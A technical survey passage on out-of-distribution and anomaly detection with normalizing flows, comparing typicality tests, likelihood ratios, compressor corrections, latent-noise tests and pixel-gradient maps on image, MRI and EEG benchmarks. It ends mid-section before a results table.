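A Gaussian in many dimensions has its highest density at the mean, but nearly all its samples lie in a thin shell about σ√d away, where d is the number of dimensions and σ is the standard deviation. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) give the example of a Gaussian centred on a uniformly grey image. The grey image has the highest density, but the samples never resemble it. They conjecture that SVHN images likewise have high density under a CIFAR-10 model without resembling its samples, so a detector should check whether an input lies in the typical set, the region where the model's samples fall.

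Membership of the typical set depends on −log p(x). The average of this quantity over the model's own samples is the entropy H, and a batch of M inputs is typical if its average is close to H:

| (1/M) Σₘ [−log p(xₘ)] − H | ≤ ε

For a single point and a Gaussian with mean μ, the left-hand side equals ½ |d − ‖x − μ‖²/σ²|. It is zero on the shell and grows both inwards and outwards, so the test rejects both the grey image and points too far from μ.

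The entropy of a deep model has no closed formula, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimate it by averaging −log p over the training images. This gave much better detection than averaging over generated samples. For a false alarm rate of about 1%, they set ε to the 99th percentile of the statistic over many batches of M held-out normal images.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and 100% of batches of ten. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25. Larger batches help because the likelihoods of individual images vary widely and overlap between the two datasets. Averaging over M images reduces this variation by a factor of √M without changing the difference between the datasets' means. If both sets of log-likelihoods were Gaussian with equal spread, the 42% for pairs of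 SVHN images would imply that the means are about 1.7 standard deviations apart, and the same test would flag 18% of single images and 99.7% of batches of ten.

This works only if all the images in a batch come from the same source. That suits checking a new camera or scanner, but not finding a tumour, which usually appears in one patient's scan among many normal ones. For single images, the results depend heavily on the model. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 0.887 with a residual flow (ResFlow) and 0.493 with Glow. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) obtained 0.790 with a newer kind of flow. The images with the highest typicality scores in their experiment were mostly simple CIFAR-10 pictures with plain backgrounds. These pictures are normal but have unusually high likelihoods.

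The test can't detect abnormal images that have the same likelihoods as normal ones. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow trained on CelebA gives CIFAR-10 photographs almost the same distribution of likelihoods as CelebA portraits. The CIFAR-10 average was even closer to the estimated entropy than that of the CelebA test images, so no threshold or batch size would have helped. A PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, a set of letters in many fonts. The test flagged 1% of batches of 25, whereas a kernel-based comparison with access to the images flagged every batch of 10. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

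An ordinary t-test for a difference in mean log-likelihood did about as well as the typicality test on the photographs, for example 44% against 42% on pairs of SVHN images. The improvement over a one-sided threshold therefore seems to come from flagging high likelihoods too, so it is weak evidence for the typical-set explanation in particular. Newer batch tests use more than one number per image. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan, 2026) compares average likelihoods at many nodes of a probabilistic circuit, a model whose nodes each give an exact probability for some of the variables.

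### Dividing by a background model

If a simple image has a high likelihood under almost any image model, a detector can separately measure the part of the likelihood that models share and remove it. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions and Features*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) measured how large this shared part is by training a "Local Glow", which divides each 32×32 image into sixteen 8×8 patches and processes each independently. Its likelihoods had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of a full Glow. Even a histogram of the differences between each pixel and the mean of its neighbourhood gave a correlation above 0.83.

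The training images had little effect on how Glow models ranked images by likelihood. For full Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a broad collection of photographs, the rank correlation was above 0.96 for every pair. The convolutional design contributes to this similarity. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the convolutions with fully connected layers, Glow fitted Fashion-MNIST much worse (4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9), but its AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81.

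A likelihood ratio subtracts the common part with the help of a second, "background" density b:

r(x) = log p(x) − log b(x)

Low values indicate abnormal images. The entropy identity from the previous section shows what the subtraction achieves. Averaged over a distribution Q of abnormal images, both log-likelihoods contain the term −H(Q), which cancels:

E_Q[r(x)] = KL(Q ‖ b) − KL(Q ‖ p)

Detection now depends on whether b's fit, relative to p's, is better on abnormal images than on normal ones, so the choice of b determines which abnormal images the ratio can detect. The simplicity of the abnormal images no longer affects the average directly.

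*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) trains b on normal images with randomly changed pixels. It treats an image as a background part and a semantic part. The changes should destroy the semantic part but preserve the background statistics, so dividing by b should leave only the semantic part. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.997 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, later papers quote 0.912 or 0.931.

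Schirrmeister and colleagues point out that Ren and colleagues did not test pairs on which plain likelihood already works. Kim and Yoon tested such pairs, using a background model trained on images in which each pixel had a 20% chance of being altered. With Glow, the likelihood ratio raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.081 to 0.848, but it created a new reversal for SVHN against CIFAR-10, where the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.108. With ResFlow, the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.964, so the failure depends on the model as well as the images.

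### Using a compressor

Serrà and colleagues (2020), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, use a lossless image compressor as the background model. A code of L(x) bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L(x)), so the ratio becomes

r(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

An image that has a high likelihood because it is simple also has a short code, so the two effects should cancel. The method needs no second network or extra images.

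The published results, such as an AUROC of 0.950 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with Glow and the compressor FLIF, are hard to use because the experiments compared abnormal test images with normal training images. Schirrmeister and colleagues, who learned this from Serrà and colleagues, used normal test images and PNG compression instead and got an AUROC of 0.754. For SVHN against CIFAR-10, correcting the likelihood reduced the AUROC from 0.983 to 0.744.

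The compressor makes a large difference. Zhang and colleagues report average code lengths of 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN with FLIF, but 5.87 and 5.68 with PNG. Their PixelCNN assigns the two datasets 3.12 and 2.13 bits per dimension. With FLIF, these averages give r = 1.07 for CIFAR-10 and 0.80 for SVHN, which is the correct order, but PNG reverses it, with values of 2.75 and 3.55. Yet Schirrmeister and colleagues reached 0.823 with PNG and a PixelCNN++, so PNG encoders or their settings probably matter too.

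This might also explain a disagreement over models trained on CelebA. Using PNG, Bomatter and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.077 against SVHN, lower than the 0.179 they got from plain likelihood. Kim and Yoon, also using PNG, measured 0.800 with ResFlow and 0.974 with Glow.

Every version of the method assumes that a compressor and a trained model respond similarly to everything except the difference between normal and abnormal. An abnormal image that is hard to compress gets a higher r, so the correction makes it look more normal. Medical signals and other unusual kinds of data may also have no suitable compressor.

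### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues train b on a million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small photographs. The normal images should then be a special case of the images that b describes. Their results with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 include LSUN, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes:

| Abnormal images | Likelihood | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to general Glow | Final scale of Glow |
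|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.929 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.828 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.600 |

Unlike the PNG ratio, this ratio also stayed accurate on the pairs where likelihood already worked, with an AUROC of 1.000 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. However, the two models need the same architecture. When a PixelCNN++ trained on the general images replaced the general Glow, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell to 0.166. PixelCNN++ fits CIFAR images much better than Glow does, but its advantage on SVHN is smaller, so the subtraction lowered the scores of the normal images more.

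The general collection must also suit the task. In a test on brain MRI scans, one scan type was treated as normal and three others as abnormal. The AUROC was 0.533 for plain likelihood, 0.683 for the ratio to the model of general photographs, and 0.783 for the ratio to a model trained on all four scan types. But that last model was trained on the scan types the detector was supposed to reject, and a hospital can't do the same for an unknown disease.

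The CIFAR-100 result shows that removing the common part leaves only a weak signal about which objects a picture contains. Some of what remains is unrelated to objects. When Schirrmeister and colleagues searched a sample of the general collection for the images with the highest ratio, they found a few birds and planes but also a strong bias toward blue pictures.

Also training p to give the general images lower likelihoods than b does raised the AUROC of the ratio to 0.986 for SVHN and 0.845 for CIFAR-100. This training uses the general images as examples of abnormal ones, so the method no longer relies on normal data alone. An ordinary classifier trained to separate CIFAR-10 from the general images, with no density model, reached 0.93 and 0.89 on the same pairs.

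### The final scale of Glow

Schirrmeister and colleagues' other score needs no background model. Their Glow processes an image at three scales, with grids of 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4 positions. After each of the first two scales, half of the output goes straight into the latent vector, as z₁ or z₂, and the other half, h₁ or h₂, continues to the next scale. The output of the last scale is z₃, which contains 768 of the 3,072 latent values. The log-likelihood is a sum of one contribution per scale, and the last of these is

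c₃(x) = log p_Z(z₃) + log |det ∂z₃/∂h₂|

To see what each part encodes, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined z₁ and z₂ from one image with z₃ from another and inverted the flow. The resulting picture showed the object from the image that supplied z₃. The first two scales dominate the total likelihood, and models trained on different datasets rank images almost identically by those scales. The average correlation between models was only 0.26 for c₃, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

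Using c₃ alone as the score raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929, while the contributions of the first and second scales give 0.070 and 0.135. The method assumes that abnormality shows up in large-scale structure. On the MRI scans, where the types differ in contrast and not in the object shown, c₃ reaches only 0.592.

### A local and a non-local model

Zhang and colleagues derive a ratio from the two autoregressive models described in the first section, a full PixelCNN and a local model whose window extends h rows or columns. They assume that the full density is a product of a local and a non-local factor:

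p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the product integrate to 1. An image needs both plausible texture and a plausible overall arrangement to have a high density under such a product. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log p_nonlocal(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_local(x) + log Z

Since Z is the same for every image, it doesn't affect the ranking, and the score is

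s(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_local(x)

Low values indicate abnormal images. Both models are autoregressive, so the score is also a sum over pixels:

s(x) = Σᵢ log [ p_full(xᵢ | all earlier pixels) / p_local(xᵢ | earlier pixels in the window) ]

Each term measures how much the pixels outside the window improve the prediction of pixel i. They should help on normal images, because the full model has learned how such images are typically arranged, but that knowledge should be useless or misleading on abnormal ones. The published averages for models trained on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The pixels outside the window reduce the code length by 0.13 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, or about 400 bits per image, but by 0.02 on CelebA and not at all on SVHN.

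As h grows, the local model approaches the full one, and once the window contains all earlier pixels the score is zero for every image. If h is too small, on the other hand, the local model can't describe ordinary texture, and some texture remains in the score. The bits per dimension that Zhang and colleagues report for models trained on Fashion-MNIST show the first part of this convergence. Subtracting the full model's figure from the local model's gives the average score:

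| Test images | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 3 | h = 4 | h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (normal) | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

The gap between clothing and digits shrinks from 0.35 to 0.09 bits. The AUROC depends on how much the score varies between images as well as on the averages, so the table does not show that h = 1 is the best choice.

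The score's AUROC was 1.000 for Fashion-MNIST against both MNIST and Omniglot, where the full PixelCNN's likelihood gave 0.074 and 0.361. It was 0.969 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.949 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where the likelihood gave 0.113 and 0.602. Most other corrections do poorly on the CelebA pair. Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 and ImageNet on the grounds that they share classes with CIFAR-10, so it's unclear how well the score separates closely related images. The score is also poorly suited to detecting abnormal textures, because when a texture has low probability under both models, the subtraction cancels most of the evidence.

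### Testing whether an image maps back to noise

Signal in the Noise, a method by Bomatter and colleagues, uses a continuous normalizing flow, which maps an image x to a latent vector z by solving a differential equation. If the model is accurate, normal images map to standard Gaussian noise. The Gaussian density depends only on the length of z, so neither the latent density nor a test of distance from the origin would reveal an obvious pattern, such as a checkerboard, in a latent vector of the expected length.

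A standard Gaussian vector with D entries is equivalent to D independent draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. For a 32×32 colour image, that makes 3,072 draws from a single test image, enough for a statistical test without a batch. The first test, the Anderson–Darling statistic, compares the distribution of the entries with the expected bell curve:

A = −D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

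Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest entry and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A large value of A means that the entries have the wrong mean, spread or shape.

This statistic ignores the order of the entries, so the method adds a second one to detect patterns. The second statistic is computed from the power spectrum of z, which gives the strength of each frequency, and equals the standard deviation of the powers divided by their mean. It is close to 1 for pure noise and well above 1 when a repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies. To combine the two statistics, the method converts each to its percentile among held-out normal images and takes the larger percentile as the anomaly score.

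Bomatter and colleagues compared this score with several others. They used the same flow for each pair, except for WAIC, which needs an ensemble of five. Density of States Estimation (DoSE) learns how the likelihood, the latent density and the volume term are distributed on normal images, and flags unusual combinations of the three. WAIC averages the log-likelihood over the ensemble and subtracts its variance.

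| Training → abnormal images | Likelihood | Typicality | PNG ratio | WAIC | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
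| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

Signal in the Noise is best or nearly best on every pair, and it doesn't succeed in one direction while failing in the other. CIFAR-10 against CelebA remains difficult, with a score of 0.671. The two statistics check only some of the ways a vector can differ from noise, so abnormal images may pass both.

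The Anderson–Darling statistic also flags some normal images because large areas of constant colour remain visible in their latent vectors. The network fails to turn these areas into noise, even for CIFAR-10 photographs. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that its U-Net architecture causes this.

Signal in the Noise also tests diffuse changes with CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption. Its method had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. The method reached 0.97 on JPEG artefacts, where likelihood had 0.45, but only 0.60 on contrast changes and 0.64 on fog. Likelihood was better on Gaussian noise, at 1.00 against 0.91.

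Bomatter and colleagues prove an upper limit on the rate of false alarms. For n held-out normal images and a target rate α, the true rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

α + 4√(log(4/δ)/n) + √(log(2/δ)/n)

With the 5,000 CIFAR-10 validation images, δ = 0.05 and a target of 5%, this comes to about 20%, so the guarantee is loose, but the measured rates on CIFAR-10 test images followed the target closely. The proof also requires new normal images to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones.

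### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

The previous section described how Kim and Yoon made SVHN images detectable by adding noise to them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and d the number of pixel values. They show that the gap in average log-likelihood between normal images and noisy abnormal ones is at least

(d/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ P_θ)

This bound rises with σ. It follows from the same entropy identity when we drop the non-negative divergence between the noisy images and the model and apply a lower bound on the entropy of a sum of independent variables.

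In practice, a detector can't add noise only to the abnormal images, because it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore adds more noise to images that look less like the training set. A ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet turns each image in the training set into a feature vector. λ is the highest cosine similarity between a test image's feature vector and any of these vectors. SPEM adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4(1 − λ) to the test image and uses the flow's likelihood of the noisy image as the score.

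With ResFlow, this raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992, for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.635 to 0.983, and for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST from 0.880 to 0.921. But λ alone, without a flow, scored 0.995, 0.989 and 0.945 on the same pairs. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise scored 0.994, 0.988 and 0.944. The flow's input then depends on the test image only through the noise level, so its likelihood is essentially a noisy measurement of λ. Kim and Yoon therefore do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone.

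They did find an advantage when they replaced λ with random numbers that separate normal from abnormal images with an AUROC of about 0.76. For a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, SPEM reached 0.816. But that flow's plain likelihood already had an AUROC of 0.997 on this pair, so the noise removed most of the useful information and the result is weak evidence for the method.

SPEM's detection results come mainly from a classifier trained on labelled photographs. The method therefore assumes that the classifier's features distinguish normal from abnormal images. On distorted MNIST digits, SPEM's AUROC was at least 0.96 for noise, blur and fog but only 0.618 for rotation and 0.703 for shifted digits, and λ alone had almost the same weaknesses.

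### A comparison on EEG recordings

Most of these comparisons use small photographs. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested four of the scores on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. They trained flows on two-second segments with 19 channels from two clinical datasets, TUAB, with more than 2,300 participants, and CAUEEG, with 1,122. Altered copies of the test segments served as the abnormal data. Some results for TUAB were:

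| Change to the recording | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies above 45 Hz weakened | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.505 | 0.822 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz weakened | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz weakened | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| 10% of channels in the wrong order | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels in random order | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
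| Different reference electrode (Cz) | 0.950 | 0.937 | 0.987 | 0.998 |

The likelihood paradox occurs here too. Signals smoothed by removing high frequencies had higher likelihoods than the originals, and completely flat segments had the highest. Typicality corrects this when the change is large but performs close to chance when it is small. It does worse than plain likelihood on shuffled channels, because shuffling lowers the likelihood as expected.

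Signal in the Noise performed best in all 15 conditions on TUAB. On CAUEEG, DoSE beat it in six of 15 conditions, mostly by small margins. Bomatter and Gouk also developed Signal in the Noise, so an independent comparison would be useful.

The benchmark also measured whether detection prevents wrong diagnoses. A classifier that labels TUAB segments as normal or pathological was 80.5% accurate on unaltered data. Accuracy fell to 67.5% when half the segments had the wrong sampling rate. With a threshold set for 1% false alarms, Signal in the Noise rejected about half of this mixed data, and accuracy on the rest was 80.7%.

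A detector can also reject data that the classifier handles well. In a smaller experiment with nine people, Bomatter and Gouk trained on one participant, and Signal in the Noise gave all eight others higher anomaly scores than that participant's new recordings. Yet the classifier was more accurate on two of those eight than on the training participant.

### Small abnormal regions

None of these image experiments tests detection of a local anomaly such as a tumour or scratch. Even the MRI test only separated one type of scan from others, and the EEG changes affect whole segments rather than brief events within them.

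In principle, corrections could make a small anomaly easier to detect by removing the variation in likelihood that comes from differences in complexity, which accounts for much of the variation between normal images. Whether they also remove the anomaly's own effect depends on the background model. For a scratch on smooth metal, a model of general photographs has learned many sharp edges, so it should give the scratch a higher probability than a model trained only on undamaged metal, and the ratio should fall as intended. Zhang and colleagues' local model learns from the same undamaged metal as the full model, so both should give the scratch's edges a low probability, and the difference between them may be small. With a compressor, the scratch lengthens the code, which offsets part of the fall in likelihood.

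The other scores have different limitations. A score from Glow's final scale may miss a thin scratch, because much of the fine detail leaves the network at the first two scales. Signal in the Noise pools the whole latent vector, which dilutes the effect of a small tumour much as the whole-image likelihood does, and imperfections in how the flow maps healthy tissue could easily hide it. Flat areas of an image remain visible at the same position in the latent vector, so the statistics could be calculated for each patch separately, but Bomatter and colleagues calculated them only for whole images.

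## Pixel gradients of a normalizing flow's likelihood

The scores in the previous section reduce an image to one number, but the score function, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood, has an entry for every pixel value. Researchers have mapped the sizes of these entries to find defects in manufactured parts and to adjust a robot's camera in bad light.

### What the gradient contains

For a flow with standard Gaussian latent variables z = f(x), the log-likelihood is −½‖f(x)‖² + log |det J_f(x)| plus a constant. Its gradient is

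∇ₓ log p(x) = −J_f(x)ᵀ z + ∇ₓ log |det J_f(x)|

The first term is large for pixels that strongly affect latent values far from zero. Each latent value z_k contributes to the entry for pixel j in proportion to ∂z_k/∂x_j, its sensitivity to that pixel.

The second term measures how the flow's stretching of space changes when a pixel changes. A linear flow stretches space equally everywhere, so the term is zero. In a flow with coupling layers, the term is large for pixels that influence the layers' log-scales.

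A single coupling layer shows how the terms interact. Suppose the layer transforms a hidden pixel h using a visible pixel v, so that z = (h + t(v)) exp(s(v)). Its contribution to the log-likelihood is −½z² + s(v), with derivatives

∂/∂h = −z eˢ

∂/∂v = −z eˢ ∂t/∂v + (1 − z²) ∂s/∂v

In the last bracket, the 1 comes from the log-determinant and the −z² from the latent density. On normal images z² averages about 1, so the two terms roughly cancel. When the layer predicts h much worse than usual, they no longer cancel, and the visible pixel also gets a large gradient, even if the error lies entirely in h.

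Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, produces the map without building the Jacobian. For a 32×32 colour image, J_f has about 9.4 million entries, but computing J_fᵀz takes one forward and one backward pass. This requires a small multiple of the computation needed for the likelihood alone.

The entry for a pixel also has a simple meaning that does not depend on the flow's architecture. For any density,

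log p(x) = log p(x_j | all other pixels) + log p(all other pixels)

and the last part does not contain x_j. The gradient at pixel j is therefore the slope of that pixel's log-density given all the others. For a Gaussian, it equals minus the error in predicting the pixel from the others, divided by the variance of that error.

### Two correlated pixels

Take two pixels that follow a Gaussian with mean zero, unit variances and correlation 0.9. The gradient is −Σ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix:

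| Pixel values | Log-density relative to the peak | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | −0.53 | (−0.53, −0.53) |
| (1, −1) | −10 | (−10, 10) |

A linear flow for this distribution is z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√3.8 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√0.2. The difference between the pixels normally varies little, so the flow magnifies it. At (1, −1) the latent vector is (0, 4.47), and multiplying it by −J_fᵀ gives (−10, 10).

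Each pixel in (1, −1) is only one standard deviation from its mean, so neither is unusual alone. The gradient is large because the two pixels differ when they normally have similar values. A gradient map can therefore reveal a broken correlation that checking each pixel's brightness separately would miss.

The gradient does not show which pixel is defective. If a defect in the first pixel changed a normal pair (−1, −1) to (1, −1), both gradient entries would still have magnitude 10. With more pixels, the large values spread to the neighbours. In a long row where each pixel has correlation 0.9 with the next and depends on the rest of the row only through its two neighbours, if one pixel is 3 and all the others are 0, the gradient is −28.6 at that pixel and 14.2 at each neighbour.

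If the defect is a wider block of pixels in this row with the value 3, and the rest are 0, the gradient has size 14.4 just inside each edge and 14.2 just outside. Further inside the block it is only 0.16, compared with a typical size (root mean square) of 3.1 at a normal pixel. The gradient map therefore outlines the block but makes its interior look more normal than ordinary background. A smooth tumour could produce the same pattern if the flow models pixels mainly through their neighbours, as RealNVP and Glow do.

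The pair (0, 0) has the highest density and a gradient of zero. A flat patch at the mean brightness therefore appears normal under both the likelihood and a gradient map that treats only large values as abnormal. One could also flag unusually small gradients, because typical samples from the two-pixel distribution do not have a gradient near zero. The root-mean-square size of each entry is 2.3.

The usual size of the gradient also varies within real images, so a raw gradient map can be bright on normal structure. *Energy-Based Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) reports this problem for energy-based models and reduces it by standardising the gradient at each pixel against its values on training images.

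### DifferNet: from image features back to pixels

*Same Same But DifferNet* (Rudolph, Wandt and Rosenhahn, 2020) uses a flow to detect manufacturing defects. Its detector, DifferNet, first passes each photograph through AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, at 448×448, 224×224 and 112×112 pixels. AlexNet is trained on ImageNet, and its weights stay fixed. Averaging each of its 256 final feature maps over all positions gives 256 numbers per size, or 768 in total. A flow with eight coupling blocks learns the distribution of these numbers on defect-free parts.

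The anomaly score is the average of −log p_Z(z) over several altered copies of the image, usually 64 rotations. It leaves out the log-determinant, although training uses it. To locate a defect, DifferNet backpropagates the full negative log-likelihood through the flow and AlexNet to the pixels. If F is the feature extractor and y = F(x), the chain rule gives

∇ₓ log p(F(x)) = J_F(x)ᵀ ∇_y log p(y)

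Here p is a density over features, not over images. The map cannot respond to changes in the image that leave the features unchanged.

Averaging over positions makes the flow less useful for locating a defect. If channel c has the value h_c(i) at position i, the flow receives y_c = (1/N) Σᵢ h_c(i), where N is the number of positions. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to h_c(i) is 1/N times its derivative with respect to y_c, so it is the same at every position. The flow determines which channels are unusual, but all the spatial detail in the map comes from AlexNet's layers, which pass gradients back only through active units.

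This can work when a defect activates a channel that is normally quiet. But when a defect removes a feature, the channel's average falls, and the gradient flows back through the places where the feature is still present. The map may therefore highlight intact parts of the object.

DifferNet also blurs the gradient before taking absolute values:

g(x) = Σ_c |G ∗ ∇x_c|

Here c runs over the colour channels, G is a Gaussian blur and ∗ denotes convolution. The blur makes the map easier to view but can cancel gradients of opposite sign. In the two-pixel example, averaging the abnormal pair's −10 and 10 gives zero, while the normal pair stays at −0.53. Taking absolute values before blurring would avoid this. Gradients that pass through AlexNet need not alternate in sign, and Rudolph and colleagues did not compare the two orders. They also average the maps of several rotated copies after rotating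 the maps back, which makes the result more stable but requires a backward pass for each copy.

The main test used photographs of ten kinds of object and five textures from MVTec AD, the predecessor of MVTec AD 2. Rudolph and colleagues report an average image-level AUROC of 0.949, although their listed results for the 15 categories average 0.947. These results ranged from 0.840 for metal grids to 0.998 for wood. Measuring the distance to the nearest training image, with the same features and rotations, gave 0.839, so the flow itself contributed much of the accuracy. DifferNet reached 0.873 with only 16 training images per category.

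Scoring rotated copies of each image raised the AUROC from 0.865 for the original image alone to 0.916 with four copies and 0.941 with 16. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles for motors, the AUROC was 0.977, and about half of the defective tiles scored higher than all 191 defect-free test tiles.

These all measure whether an image contains a defect. For localisation, the paper shows example maps, which it describes as accurate for many types, sizes and shapes of defect. MVTec AD includes masks of the defective pixels, but the paper gives no pixel-level AUROC or overlap score. The paper notes that the gradients look speckled on larger defects and suggests that the pixels behind the relevant features are unevenly distributed within the region. The examples show that the method can locate some defects, but not how often it does or how many normal pixels it highlights.

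Later studies of DifferNet also focused on whole images. In *Computer Vision and Normalizing Flow Based Defect Detection*, Kuang, Tie and colleagues (2020) applied it to videos from a bottle factory. The detector often flagged varying backgrounds as defects, so they first cropped each product and removed the background. The system then reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a test set of only 47 images.

*Attention Modules Improve Image-Level Anomaly Detection for Industrial Inspection* (Vieira e Silva, Simões and colleagues, 2024) tested DifferNet on drone photographs of power-line components. DifferNet's average AUROC was 0.925, while the standard versions of five newer methods scored 0.733 to 0.906. On MVTec AD, where the camera position and background are fixed, DifferNet scored 0.947 and the same five methods scored 0.970 to 0.991. DifferNet's averaging of features over positions may be less of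 a disadvantage when the object's position varies, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. It also did not test the gradient maps, because it used only image-level labels.

In *Fully Convolutional Cross-Scale-Flows for Image-based Defect Detection*, Rudolph, Wehrbein and colleagues (2021) stopped using the averaged features of their earlier model, DifferNet. They say that averaging loses important positional information, and their new flow keeps a latent vector for each location.

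### Tuning a camera by the whole-image likelihood

Most detectors reject an abnormal input. A robot can also try to take a better picture. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Adaptive Computer Vision*, adjusted a camera to make its images more likely under a flow:

maximise over θ: log p(F(C(θ)))

C(θ) is the image that the camera takes with settings θ. The seven settings were backlight compensation, brightness, contrast, exposure, gain, saturation and sharpness. The features F came from YOLOv4, a network that draws labelled boxes around objects. The flow learned the distribution of these features on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The method assumes that YOLOv4 works better on images that resemble its training data.

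To check that the settings affected the log-likelihood enough, the researchers took 10,000 pictures of a fixed laboratory scene with the ceiling light on and 10,000 with it off, choosing the settings at random. The log-likelihoods varied widely in both cases, so an evolutionary search could find good settings by keeping the best ones and randomly altering them. The search tested 200 settings per scene.

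The main experiment covered 13 scenes with difficult lighting, reflections and clutter. The settings with the highest likelihood raised YOLOv4's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from about 0.42 with the camera's defaults to about 0.46, a gain of 3.9 percentage points. Individual scenes ranged from a loss of 10.6 points to a gain of 34.9. Most changed little, so a few large improvements account for much of the average gain. The settings with the lowest likelihood gave an F1 score of only 0.07. Likelihood was therefore useful for identifying very bad settings, but much less useful for improving on ordinary ones.

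### Making the Flow Glow: tuning by gradients in local regions

A whole-image score is poorly suited to a scene with one very bright light. No single exposure makes everything visible, but a camera can often show the objects around the light if the light itself is overexposed. Kristoffersson Lind, Triebel and Krüger (2024), in *Making the Flow Glow*, therefore replaced the likelihood of the whole image with the average absolute gradient inside the boxes that the object detector proposes:

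minimise over θ: (1/|R|) Σ_{j∈R} |∂ log p(F(C(θ))) / ∂x_j|

R is the union of the boxes and |R| is the number of pixels in it. For colour images, the method averages over the colour channels. If the detector proposes no boxes, R is the whole image.

The paper uses the derivative of p, whereas the first author's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation for Adaptable and Reliable Robotic Vision* (Kristoffersson Lind, 2026), uses that of log p, as in the formula above. The choice doesn't affect the pattern within one image, because ∇p = p ∇log p and p is the same for every pixel. It does matter when comparing images taken with different settings. In the two-pixel example, each entry of ∇p has size 0.11 for the normal pair (1, 1) but only 0.00017 for the abnormal pair (1, −1), because the abnormal pair's density is so low, and the score would therefore rank the pairs in the wrong order.

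The score requires only that gradients are usually larger in abnormal regions than in normal ones. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues justify it with a stronger assumption, that normal images lie near a maximum of the density, where gradients are small. This is doubtful in high dimensions, where samples from a Gaussian lie far from its peak and have substantial gradients. The gradient can also be close to zero on an abnormal image if the model has a separate peak there.

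#### Whole images and detected objects

A first test compared the likelihood with the average absolute gradient over the whole image. The flows used EfficientNet features, and the threshold allowed 5% false alarms. The table gives the share of abnormal images detected:

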